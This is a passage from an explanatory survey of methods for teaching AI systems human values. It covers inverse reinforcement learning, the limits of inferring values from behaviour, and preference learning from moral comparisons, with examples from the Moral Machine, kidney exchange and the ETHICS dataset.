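The group difference was statistically significant only in round 1, the only round the IRL algorithm learned from. In round 2 the researchers measured the onions participants took from the bridge, so round 3 was the only other measure of sharing. Latino participants still tended to share more in round 3, but the difference was no longer significant. This doesn't prove the difference had disappeared, because half the participants had just met a generous partner and roughly doubled their own sharing from round 1, which may have obscured it. But if one minute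 with a helpful stranger can change sharing this much, a reward learned from round 1 partly reflects the situation people were in and not only a lasting value.

The stakes were also low. Participants were paid US$2 for about ten minutes, whatever they scored, so giving away an onion lost them only points. The researchers think this may have enlarged the difference between the groups, and that paying cash for each soup might change it. They did not ask participants what they believed about their partner or what they intended by sharing. They also point out that they studied only two groups and one behaviour, and that the game offered one obvious way to be kind, while real dilemmas may have no right answer.

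Another of their examples shows the risk of inferring values from a single setting. Maasai men in East Africa played the Trust Game, a standard experiment on lending and repaying money. They played differently when the experimenter presented the game in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. An algorithm trained only on one version would have learned a different reward from one trained only on the other, even though the men's culture was the same.

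The study is good evidence that IRL can turn a modest difference in real people's behaviour into an interpretable difference in rewards, but weak evidence about the values of Latino or White Americans. In 2023 the researchers wrote of agents acquiring a community's "moral, ethical, and cultural codes", while their 2025 article more modestly describes a proof of concept for a limited type of altruistic behaviour. They also warn that an agent trained this way would pick up a group's prejudices, and suggest filtering what it learns and does. Someone would have to choose the filter, and observing the group would not be enough to decide which one to use.

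### What a value means and how much it counts

Two people can act differently because they care about a value to different degrees or understand it differently. The two caseworkers described earlier, one favouring a lottery and the other favouring whoever has waited longest, may care about fairness equally. A single reward function, such as the one learned from the cooking game, mixes the two kinds of difference.

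Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues separate them. A *value grounding* is the computable meaning of a value in one setting, such as the fuel a route consumes as a measure of sustainability. *Value weights* are the relative importance that a person gives to different values. The agent's reward function becomes a vector, with one number per value, and a person's overall reward is the weighted sum:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a)

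Here R₁ to Rₘ are the groundings of m values, and w₁ to wₘ are the person's weights.

Their example is a choice between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability. The motorway is slightly slower but saves fuel, so it scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. This driver takes the motorway, even though efficiency matters more to them and the city route is more efficient.

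The weights mean little without the grounding. If fuel were measured in units twice as large, the sustainability scores would halve, and the same weights would favour the city, at −4.6, over the motorway, at −4.8. A statement such as "this person values efficiency twice as much as sustainability" is therefore incomplete unless we also know how each value is measured.

### Learning the two parts separately

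Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn the grounding from comparisons. For each value, an expert compares two courses of action and states how much better one of them serves that value. The method expresses the strength of the comparison as

y = exp(A(τ)) / (exp(A(τ)) + exp(A(τ′)))

where A(τ) is the total score of one course of action on the value and A(τ′) is the score of the other. On sustainability, the motorway against the city gives y = 0.69, where 0.5 would mean no difference. A neural network learns scores that reproduce these numbers. A bare statement that the motorway saves fuel would not be enough, since the size of the saving determines whether it can make up for lost time.

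They then keep the grounding fixed and use maximum-entropy IRL to infer the weights from behaviour. This leaves only one weight per value to learn, and the result is easy to interpret.

The method assumes that someone has already listed the relevant values and that everyone whose weights it learns understands them in roughly the same way. It also assumes that people choose mainly on the basis of those values, with other motives only breaking ties, and that a large gain on one value can make up for a loss on another. The two caseworkers with different ideas of fairness would violate the assumption of a shared understanding, and the algorithm could record their disagreement about what fairness means as a disagreement about how important it is.

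### Firefighters and drivers

The first test simulated a fire in a tall building. It involved two values: professionalism (following good firefighting practice) and proximity (saving as many lives as possible, even under hard conditions). Evacuating people from a fierce fire without knowing the state of the building serves proximity well but professionalism badly. The researchers created six simulated firefighters, ranging from one who cared only about proximity to one who cared only about professionalism.

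The algorithm recovered every weight to within about 0.002, estimating weights of 0.2 and 0.8 as 0.201 and 0.800, for example. The learned values gave the same ranking as the true ones for more than 99% of 1,000 random pairs of action sequences. But conditions were ideal, because the simulated firefighters chose exactly as the method assumes and the algorithm had access to their full policies instead of a limited sample of their actions.

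The second test used a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai, with simulated drivers that chose routes based on sustainability (fuel), comfort (slower roads) and efficiency (travel time). The learned grounding agreed with the true one in every comparison tested, and the agents chose the same routes as the drivers, apart from ties. The learned weights were less accurate. The table shows five of the ten drivers, with weights listed in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

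| True weights | Learned weights | Agreement on random pairs of routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The driver in the second row ignores sustainability, yet the algorithm assigned that value a weight of 0.148. Driving on faster roads also tended to use less fuel, so a driver in a hurry takes much the same roads as one who wants to save fuel. The driver in the last row weighs all three values equally, and its trips had almost the same average fuel use, comfort and travel time as those of the driver who ignored sustainability.

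The error in the weights matters to anyone who wants to know what the driver values, or who will use the weights where speed and fuel economy conflict, but not for an agent that only has to drive on these roads. Even on this map, the weights learned for the second driver misranked one in twenty random pairs of routes. More trips over the same roads would not help much, because the algorithm had already matched the driver's choices exactly.

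Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results extend to real data. They have tried a related method on real data, but only for single choices, not sequences of actions. They also doubt that a multicultural society would share one grounding, and note that weights may change with context. For example, a driver who usually wants speed may give priority to sustainability in a densely populated area. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, had already simulated agents that learn a separate reward for each norm and change priorities with context.

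### Asking which trade-off people want

An agent can ask about the weights instead of inferring them from behaviour. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) learned the separate rewards from demonstrations and the weights from comparisons, the reverse of the later method. Each learned reward represents whatever a particular demonstrator seemed to be pursuing, which need not correspond to a named value. A designer can also add a hand-written reward for the agent's main task.

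MORAL starts with many candidate sets of weights and trains an agent on their average. From time to time, a person is shown two of the agent's attempts and chooses the better one. MORAL treats the choice as following the Boltzmann model with β = 1, where attempt τ is worth w · r(τ) to the person, w is a candidate set of weights, and r(τ) lists the attempt's total on each reward. Candidates that predicted the choice become more probable.

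Suppose one attempt scores 0.2 for fighting a fire and 1.0 for rescuing people, and another scores 0.8 and 0.6. Equal weights give the first attempt a 47.5% chance of being preferred, while weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give it 57.4%. If the person chooses the first attempt, the odds of the unequal weights over the equal ones rise by a factor of about 1.2. One answer provides little information, so MORAL looks for pairs that will rule out many candidate weights whichever attempt the person chooses.

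The emergency task placed six lost people and a fire extinguisher on a small grid. The designers wrote a reward for using the extinguisher, and the agent learned from 50 demonstrations to rescue people. The answers to its questions always put saving more people first and fighting the fire for longer second. After 25 questions, the agent saved an average of 5.76 of the six people and scored 40.1 for fighting the fire. A method that learned a single reward from comparisons alone needed 1,000 questions to save an average of 5.62 people, and scored 12.3 on the fire. But it had neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written reward, so the gap partly reflects the difference in inputs.

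The delivery task contained a moral conflict. An agent had 50 steps in which it could deliver packages, help people or clean dirty tiles, and it broke any vase it walked into. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, but both avoided the vases. With 25 questions per run, MORAL produced agents that mostly matched the requested balance between delivering, helping and cleaning. Agents that gave more weight to deliveries tended to break more vases, because the hand-written delivery reward did not penalize breaking them.

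Peschl and colleagues then removed the delivery reward and had every question answered in favour of whichever attempt broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. Both learned rewards discouraged breaking vases, and since their weights could not be negative, no combination of the two could encourage it. This stops a malicious person answering the questions from overriding conduct that every demonstrator agrees on, but it would also preserve a prejudice they all shared.

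Programs supplied all the demonstrations and answers in both tasks. Peschl and colleagues expected people to be less consistent, so they replaced some of the answers in the delivery task with random ones. When one answer in ten was random, the agents matched the requested balance much less closely. Even when three in ten were random, carefully chosen questions worked slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers.

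## Why behaviour does not settle what a person values

Earlier, a person who shared coins with a stranger in 20% of choices seemed to find sharing expensive. Under the Boltzmann model, that rate of sharing means only that

β(r_share − r_keep) = −1.39

and many pairs of numbers satisfy this equation. If β = 1, sharing is worth 1.39 less to the person than keeping. If β = 2, it is worth 0.69 less, and the person picks the better option more reliably. If β = −1, sharing is worth 1.39 *more* than keeping, and the person usually picks the option they value less. An agent acting for this person should keep the coins if β is 1 or 2 and share them if β is −1.

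A negative β describes a familiar kind of person, one who values sharing but reliably fails to share. Researchers normally exclude this case by assuming that β is positive, although the recorded choices are consistent with a negative β.

*Partial identifiability* means that several reward functions fit the data equally well. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and how people choose. Suppose an analyst assumes that β = 1. Rewards of 0 for sharing and 1.39 for keeping fit the data, and so do rewards of 5 and 6.39. This partial identifiability is harmless here because both pairs rank keeping above sharing. But if the person's β is really −1, misspecification causes the analyst to get the ranking backwards.

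Observing the same choice more times solves neither problem. Partial identifiability at least leaves the analyst with a visible range of possible answers, but a misspecified model can converge on one wrong answer with growing confidence. The analyst could avoid assuming a wrong value for β by inferring it too, but all three explanations would then be possible again, making the reward less identifiable.

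### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behavioural data can reveal both a person's values and their failings. Their argument has four premises:

1. Behaviour results from a reward and a *planner*, which is the procedure, biases included, that turns the reward into actions.
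2. Many combinations of planner and reward produce the same behaviour.
3. Some absurd combinations are about as simple as any combination can be.
4. The combination that people would recognise as reasonable is more complex.

If all four hold, a preference for simple explanations (Occam's razor) will not lead an observer to the person's real values.

The split into planner and reward, written p(R) = π, is very permissive because a planner can be any function from rewards to policies. However, the split does assume that the person already has a reward to find.

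Many combinations of reward and planner fit a person's behaviour, because any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always outputs what the person actually does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation could not help.

That planner is artificial, but a more realistic one causes the same problem. In the earlier example, sharing three coins scored 1.61 for having shared, minus 1 for each coin, which gave −1.39. Suppose instead that the person values each coin at only 0.4, but temptation makes them weigh coins 2.5 times too heavily when they choose. The total that drives the choice is then 1.61 − 2.5 × 0.4 × 3, which is also −1.39. Because 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, both explanations predict the same behaviour at every price. Yet by the tempted person's own values, sharing three coins is better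 than keeping them by 1.61 − 1.2 = 0.41. Watching the person at a second price helped to forecast their behaviour earlier, but here it would not reveal whether they are selfish or weak-willed.

### What "simple" measures

When many theories fit the same data, scientists tend to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. By this measure, a planner and a reward are simple together if a short program can describe them both, whether or not the explanation sounds natural.

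Any planner and reward that reproduce the behaviour contain enough information to generate it. Their program therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Three absurd explanations come close to this minimum:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs the behaviour anyway.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the highest immediate reward.
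- The person gets −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the lowest immediate reward.

A person who is good at maximising one reward behaves exactly like a person who is equally good at minimising its opposite. Any explanation of behaviour can be turned into its opposite by reversing the signs, which adds only a few lines to the program that describes the behaviour. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore cannot separate a person's values from the opposite values.

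This result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is written as "0" and every other explanation is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" language to express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number. That requirement seems fair, since a language that broke it would have the answer built in.

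Other measures of simplicity do not help much. If running time counts as well as length, the explanation that the person wants nothing remains as simple as before, because its planner just runs the behaviour. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the same explanation, because its reward is zero everywhere. Limiting only the planner's complexity favours the other two absurd explanations. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but would admit mixtures of them.

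The claim that the reasonable explanation is more complex has the weakest support. Armstrong and Mindermann call their case for it mostly qualitative and state it as a conjecture. They point out that a full account of someone's biases would need a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If judgments of what counts as a mistake vary like this, an explanation that includes such judgments contains information that the behaviour does not.

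Even without the conjecture, simplicity alone does not identify what a person values. If the brain computes actions from a compact set of wants, the shortest program for the behaviour might be that computation, and the true explanation would then be as simple as the absurd ones. Simplicity would still not distinguish it from them, or from its sign-reversed counterpart, which would be equally simple.

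### What has to be added

People infer each other's preferences every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. In moral cases, such an assumption can contain much of the moral content. For example, someone who decides that keeping the coins is a lapse rather than a preference has already taken a view about what the person values.

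Evidence about how the decision-maker reasons could also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. The same action fits two exactly opposite rewards. If Alice were a program, its code might show whether it estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's confidence. But this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no labelled variables.

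The simplest remedy is to ask the person. If they say "I wish I shared more", that supports the temptation explanation. But answering a question is also behaviour, and someone who wants to look generous might give the same answer. The observer has to assume that people know their own values and report them honestly. This is easier to defend than assuming that they always act on those values, though Armstrong and Mindermann note that how people assess their own values can change even with the order of the questions.

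### Changes of reward that leave behaviour unchanged

Even if the observer knows exactly how the person chooses, the reward may still be ambiguous. Skalse and Abate considered rewards that depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. They proved that, for a known β and discount factor, two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann behaviour if and only if two kinds of change, alone or combined, turn one into the other.

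*Potential shaping* moves reward between earlier and later times:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ assigns any number to each state. *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same:

E[ R₂(s, a, S′) ] = E[ R₁(s, a, S′) ]

where the average is over the next state S′.

Both are possible in the two-day housing problem, where giving the unit away earns 5 and holding it for an 80% chance of 10 is worth 7.2 at γ = 0.9. Potential shaping can set Φ to 10 for every situation that can arise tomorrow and to 0 otherwise. Holding then earns 0.9 × 10 = 9 immediately, and every outcome tomorrow earns 10 less than before, so housing a severe case earns 0 and an empty unit earns −10. Holding is still worth 9 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (−10) = 7.2, so a caseworker with this reward would behave exactly like the original one.

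Redistribution could add a bonus of 8 to the original reward for holding the unit when nobody turns up tomorrow, and a penalty of 2 for holding it when a severe case turns up. The average change is 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 2 = 0, so behaviour again stays the same.

These ambiguities do no harm if the agent uses the reward in the environment where it was learned. Skalse and Abate proved that a reward learned from Boltzmann behaviour then ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, provided the behavioural model is correct. The same holds for *maximum causal entropy*, a form of maximum-entropy IRL that handles chance outcomes. If the person always acts optimally, the observer learns which policies are best but usually not how the others compare.

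Rewards that used to be equivalent can lead to different choices in a new situation. If the chance of a severe case falls to 0.3, holding is worth 2.7 under the original reward, and the agent should give the unit away. Under the redistributed reward, the bonus and penalty now add 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 2 = 5 on average. Holding is then worth 7.7, so the agent keeps the unit empty, largely because of the bonus it expects when nobody comes.

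A change in discounting can cause the same problem. At γ = 0.5, holding is worth 4 under the original reward and 8 under the shaped one. Even a tiny change in γ can be enough if the shaping is large. With Φ set to −300 instead of 10, holding is worth 7.2 under both rewards at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.89, it is worth 7.12 under the original reward and 4.12 under the shaped one, so the two agents make opposite choices.

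Skalse and Abate proved that this is a general problem. Whenever the odds change at all, some rewards that fit the original behaviour equally well become as different as two rewards can be. The same happens when the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions do not affect what happens next. This weakens the case for learning a reward instead of copying a policy. The proof shows that the behaviour does not rule out the bad rewards, but not that an algorithm will usually choose one.

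Researchers can exclude many of the rewards that fit a person's behaviour by restricting the form of the reward. A housing model with only two numbers, r_mod and r_sev, cannot reward the agent for an empty day. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept that some of their negative results may not hold under such restrictions. The restriction excludes rewards that the data could not, but it helps only if the person's real values have the assumed form.

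Earlier work cited by Skalse and Abate shows that watching people in several environments also helps. If the caseworker gives the unit away when the chance of a severe case is 0.3, that choice rules out the reward with the bonus for empty days. But this method addresses ambiguity about the reward when the planner is known. It cannot distinguish selfishness from temptation in the coin example, because both explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment that differs only in price.

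### How far a person may depart from the model

Real people do not follow any of the standard models exactly, so it matters how much error each model tolerates. Skalse and Abate (2023) gave exact conditions for a learned reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and for it to meet the stricter goal of ranking all policies correctly.

| Assumed model | Departures that preserve the best policies | Departures that preserve the full ranking |
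|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong positive value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

Suppose a person keeps all their coins 30% of the time, shares half 60% of the time and gives them all away 10% of the time. They value sharing half most and keeping everything least, but habit makes them keep the coins more often than their values would suggest. A Boltzmann model correctly ranks sharing half first, but wrongly ranks keeping everything above giving everything away. An agent using the inferred reward would correctly share half when it could, but would wrongly keep everything if the only other option were to give everything away.

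The Boltzmann model assumes that the action a person takes most often is the one they value most. This assumption fails for someone who usually gives in to temptation and takes the action they value less. The model can therefore accommodate occasional lapses but not a regular failure to live up to one's values, which is a common kind of moral failure.

All three models are also sensitive to errors about the discount factor or the odds. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward, and left the question for later work. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance guarantees that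 optimising one instead of the other does little harm. Their longer treatment proves that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, an error below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed, and two rewards that far apart are almost unrelated.

How much this matters in practice depends on how freely the reward can vary. In the two-number housing model, if a caseworker holds the unit at γ = 0.9, then r_mod ≤ 0.72 × r_sev. At γ = 0.89 the limit falls only slightly, to 0.712. Large errors arise when the model allows large rewards that nearly cancel out, as in the example with Φ = −300.

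Small errors in the record of behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference. Someone who shares in 50.1% of choices seems to prefer sharing, and someone who shares in 49.9% seems to prefer keeping, but a realistic sample would be too small to distinguish them. A person so close to indifference loses little from the mistake, although the measure counts it as total because it rescales all rewards to the same size. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their basic proof relies on such near-zero rewards, but they also show that requiring rewards to be large does not remove the problem, because potential shaping can enlarge a reward without making the person care more about anything.

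### Better models of human error

These theorems are about worst-case guarantees, so a more accurate model of people may still improve typical results. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who built many biases from behavioural psychology into simulated people. A wrong model sometimes led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

Standard models of discounting assume that each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same factor, but much behavioural research finds that people discount *hyperbolically*, with value falling steeply over short delays and more gradually over long ones. Suppose a caseworker divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On the day itself, giving the unit to a moderate case is worth 5 and waiting a day for a possible severe case is worth 8/2 = 4, so the caseworker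 gives it away. A week earlier, the same options were worth 5/8 = 0.63 and 8/9 = 0.89, so the caseworker planned to wait.

A standard model fitted to the final decision would infer impatience or little concern for severe need. A hyperbolic model can explain both the plan and the decision, but it does not determine which of the two an agent should respect. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, extend their analysis of ambiguity to people who discount hyperbolically. A more realistic model thus reduces misspecification, but more than one reward function can still fit the behaviour.

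Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them. Skalse and Abate describe experiments in which Shah and colleagues learned the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties. Learning both at once from the same behaviour brings back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, unless the designer adds an assumption about what people are like.

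### People who are still learning

All the models so far assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. But someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers, so their early choices are poor evidence of their taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer in such cases. The learner acts, receives rewards and improves. The observer sees only the actions and must estimate the reward function at each step.

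The answer depends on how the learner improves. A *no-regret learner* is one whose average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. To find that learner's best action, the observer can simply assume at each step that the learner's last action was the best one. If the learner's total loss after T choices is at most f(T), and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most

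1 + f(T)

The observer therefore does almost as well as the learner. When there are several states, the observer remembers the last action in each, and the 1 becomes the number of states.

In general, the observer cannot learn anything more about a no-regret learner's reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this using a person who always takes the same action. The person may value only that action, or may value all actions equally and have no reason to switch. Someone who always keeps the coins, for example, might hate sharing or might be indifferent to it. The person is a no-regret learner in both cases and behaves identically. Any method the observer uses will therefore fail in at least one case, with a total error that grows in proportion to the number of choices, so the average error never disappears.

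A *Boltzmann learner* reveals more. This person chooses by the Boltzmann formula using their current estimates of the rewards, and those estimates approach the truth over time. Since they continue to take worse actions occasionally, the frequency of each action indicates how bad it seems to them. The observer counts the actions so far and inverts the formula:

R(a) = (1/β) × (log p(a) − average log p) + constant

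where p(a) is the share of choices in which the person took action a.

Suppose someone shares coins half the time in their first 100 choices, while they are learning how much they mind sharing, and 20% of the time after that. After 1,000 choices their overall rate is 23%, and at β = 1 the inferred difference in value between sharing and keeping is −1.21. After 10,000 choices the rate is 20.3% and the difference is −1.37, close to the true −1.39. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total error grows more slowly than the number of choices, as long as no action becomes too rare. They prove a similar guarantee for several states, giving less weight to states the person seldom visits.

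Mistakes can therefore be useful evidence, because a person who stops making them reveals what they like best but not how they rank everything else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues themselves doubt how useful it is to know only the best action, and it may not be enough for an agent that has to act when that action is unavailable.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' positive result also holds only if the observer knows β and fixes the overall level of the rewards by convention, and the person tries every action. They add that perfect Boltzmann behaviour is unrealistic, because it eventually requires exact knowledge of the rewards. They offer only conjectures about whether the observer can match a Boltzmann learner's choice probabilities efficiently, and they leave rewards that vary by chance to future work.

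A further difficulty is that moral decisions may not provide the feedback their model assumes. In the model, the learner finds out the reward of each action after taking it, as a viewer finds out whether a film was enjoyable. A caseworker who turns a family away may never find out what happened to them, and even a full account of the consequences would not show whether the decision was fair.

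## Learning from moral judgments and pairwise choices

Asking people moral questions avoids some of the problems of inferring their values from what they do. A caseworker who says which of two families should get a place does not have to turn the other family away, so temptation and habit have less influence on the answer. The designer can also ask about cases that are missing from the caseworker's records. *Preference learning* fits a model to such answers and uses the model to rank options nobody has compared. The designer still has to assume that the pattern in the answers holds in new cases.

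### From choices to scores

The standard model of comparisons is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each option i a positive score pᵢ and predicts that

P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Suppose 75% of people would give a kidney to patient A over patient B, and 60% would give it to B over C. The odds are 3 to 1 in the first comparison and 1.5 to 1 in the second. If we set C's score to 1, B's is 1.5 and A's is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The model therefore predicts that 4.5/5.5, or about 82%, would choose A over C, even though nobody has compared those two. Doubling every score changes no prediction, because only the ratios between scores matter. With r = ln p, the formula becomes the Boltzmann model of a choice between two actions, with β = 1.

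The 82% depends on the assumption that each patient has one score that stays the same whoever the other patient is. A group's choices can violate this assumption even if each person is consistent. Suppose 35% of people rank the patients A, B, C, 40% rank them C, A, B, and 25% rank them B, C, A. Then 75% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, as before, but only 35% prefer A to C. The majority preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. Asking people to choose between A and C directly would reveal the problem.

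### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of moral comparisons comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each session has 13 dilemmas, and in each one the visitor chooses which of two groups the car will kill. The groups may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally. Each group is drawn from 20 types of character, including a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a female doctor and a dog. Some dilemmas isolate one contrast, such as old against young, while others mix characters at random.

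Edmond Awad and colleagues published the main results in 2018, based on about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) notes that the preferences also varied substantially between cultures. Visitors chose to visit the site, so the sample is not representative of any country, despite its size.

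### Letting models of voters vote

The website's purpose was to find out how people judge such cases. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used its data to automate the decision, for emergencies in which technical and legal rules leave the car no better option. They had 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million voters, and proceeded in four steps:

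1. Describe each outcome x by 23 numbers, such as how many characters of each type it involves and whether they are passengers.
2. Fit a set of weights w to each voter, so that the voter's score for an outcome is w · x. The chance of choosing x over z is Φ(w · (x − z)), where Φ is an S-shaped curve much like the one in the Bradley–Terry model.
3. Average the weights of all the voters.
4. In a new dilemma, choose the outcome with the highest score under the average weights.

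Different voting rules often produce different winners, so the designer would normally have to choose a rule. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this choice is unnecessary once a single model of this kind represents the voters. The option with the highest score is then a winner under every rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking.

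Replacing 1.3 million models with their average could still change the outcome, so the researchers compared the average model's choice with the result of a vote among the individual models in 3,000 dilemmas. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Both sides of this comparison rely on fitted models, so the figures do not measure agreement with the voters themselves. Each voter had given only about 14 answers. In a simulation where the true preferences were known, models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time when fitted to 30 answers per voter and 92.4% when fitted to 100. Noothigattu and colleagues also describe a project with a food charity in Pittsburgh, where many participants answered as many as 100 questions and the models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

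Averaging gives more influence to voters with larger weights. Suppose 60 voters give youth a weight of 1 and 40 give it a weight of −2. The average is −0.2, so the car would favour older people against the majority's wishes. If the 60 exaggerated and reported a weight of 2, the average would be 0.4 and they would win. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) studies what happens when two groups can report their weights strategically. Whenever the groups reach a stable pair of strategies, the majority wins every dispute between them. Letting one randomly chosen voter decide would remove the reason to exaggerate, but it has other serious shortcomings. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) examines rules meant to give groups influence in proportion to their size over a series of decisions. Researchers cannot determine from the comparisons alone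 which of these methods is fair.

### Learning weights for kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but medically incompatible donors swap donors. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* used the Bradley–Terry model to learn which patients people would prioritise. Rachel Freedman and her co-authors first asked 100 people which patient traits should count. The most popular were age (80 mentions in favour, 10 against), health-related behaviour such as drinking (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9). The survey had given age as an example, which probably raised its total.

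The researchers combined two versions of each trait into eight patient profiles, and 289 other people compared all 28 pairs. The table shows four of the profiles.

| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| Aged 30, rarely drank, skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| Aged 70, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
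| Aged 70, drank heavily, skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The top two scores imply that about 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second, but not that saving the first is four times as important. If everyone preferred the first patient only slightly, the share would be 100% and the ratio of the scores would be infinite. Noothigattu and colleagues thought the method's main limitation was that it uses such scores as measures of social benefit.

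Freedman and her co-authors had similar doubts, so they used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the plans that reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score.

Even as a tie-breaker, the ranking had a large effect on who was matched. In simulations of five years of matching, the standard algorithm and the new one both matched about 62% of patients, but the new one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Most of the difference was among patients and donors with blood types that are hard to match. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order changed very little, so the order of the scores mattered more than their exact size, which was in doubt.

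The method pools everyone's answers, so it always puts the same profile first even though some people disagreed. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, instead learned how the weights vary across people and drew a new set of weights for each patient and donor who joined the exchange. On a scale where 1 is the most preferred of the eight profiles, the typical recipient ranked 3.24 with the drawn weights, 3.66 with fixed scores and 4.06 with no priorities. This test favours the new method because it scores each match by the same drawn weights that the method optimises for.

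### Judging written situations

A list of features can describe a kidney patient or a car crash, but everyday moral questions involve too many details to list. Researchers therefore trained language models on written situations. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, released ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for five tasks:

- **Justice:** decide whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable.
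- **Deontology:** decide whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a supposed duty of someone's role, is reasonable.
- **Virtue ethics:** decide whether a character trait fits a person's behaviour.
- **Utilitarianism:** decide which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it.
- **Commonsense morality:** decide whether the narrator did something clearly wrong.

Paid workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote most of the examples in ETHICS. Longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only those on which at least 95% of voters agreed. They discarded examples on which people disagreed, so ETHICS mostly tests widely shared judgments rather than dilemmas.

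For the utilitarian task, a model learns a number U for each situation. Training minimises

−log σ( U(s₁) − U(s₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

and s₁ is the situation that people found more pleasant. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with U as the logarithm of the score.

The best model in 2020, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0% across the five tasks. It scored 47.9% on a harder test with fewer superficial clues, where random guessing would score 24.2%. GPT-3, a much larger model that saw only a few examples of each task, averaged 39.3% across the five tasks and scored 32.3% on the harder test. On three of the tasks, a model got credit only if it answered a whole group of related examples correctly, which lowered the averages.

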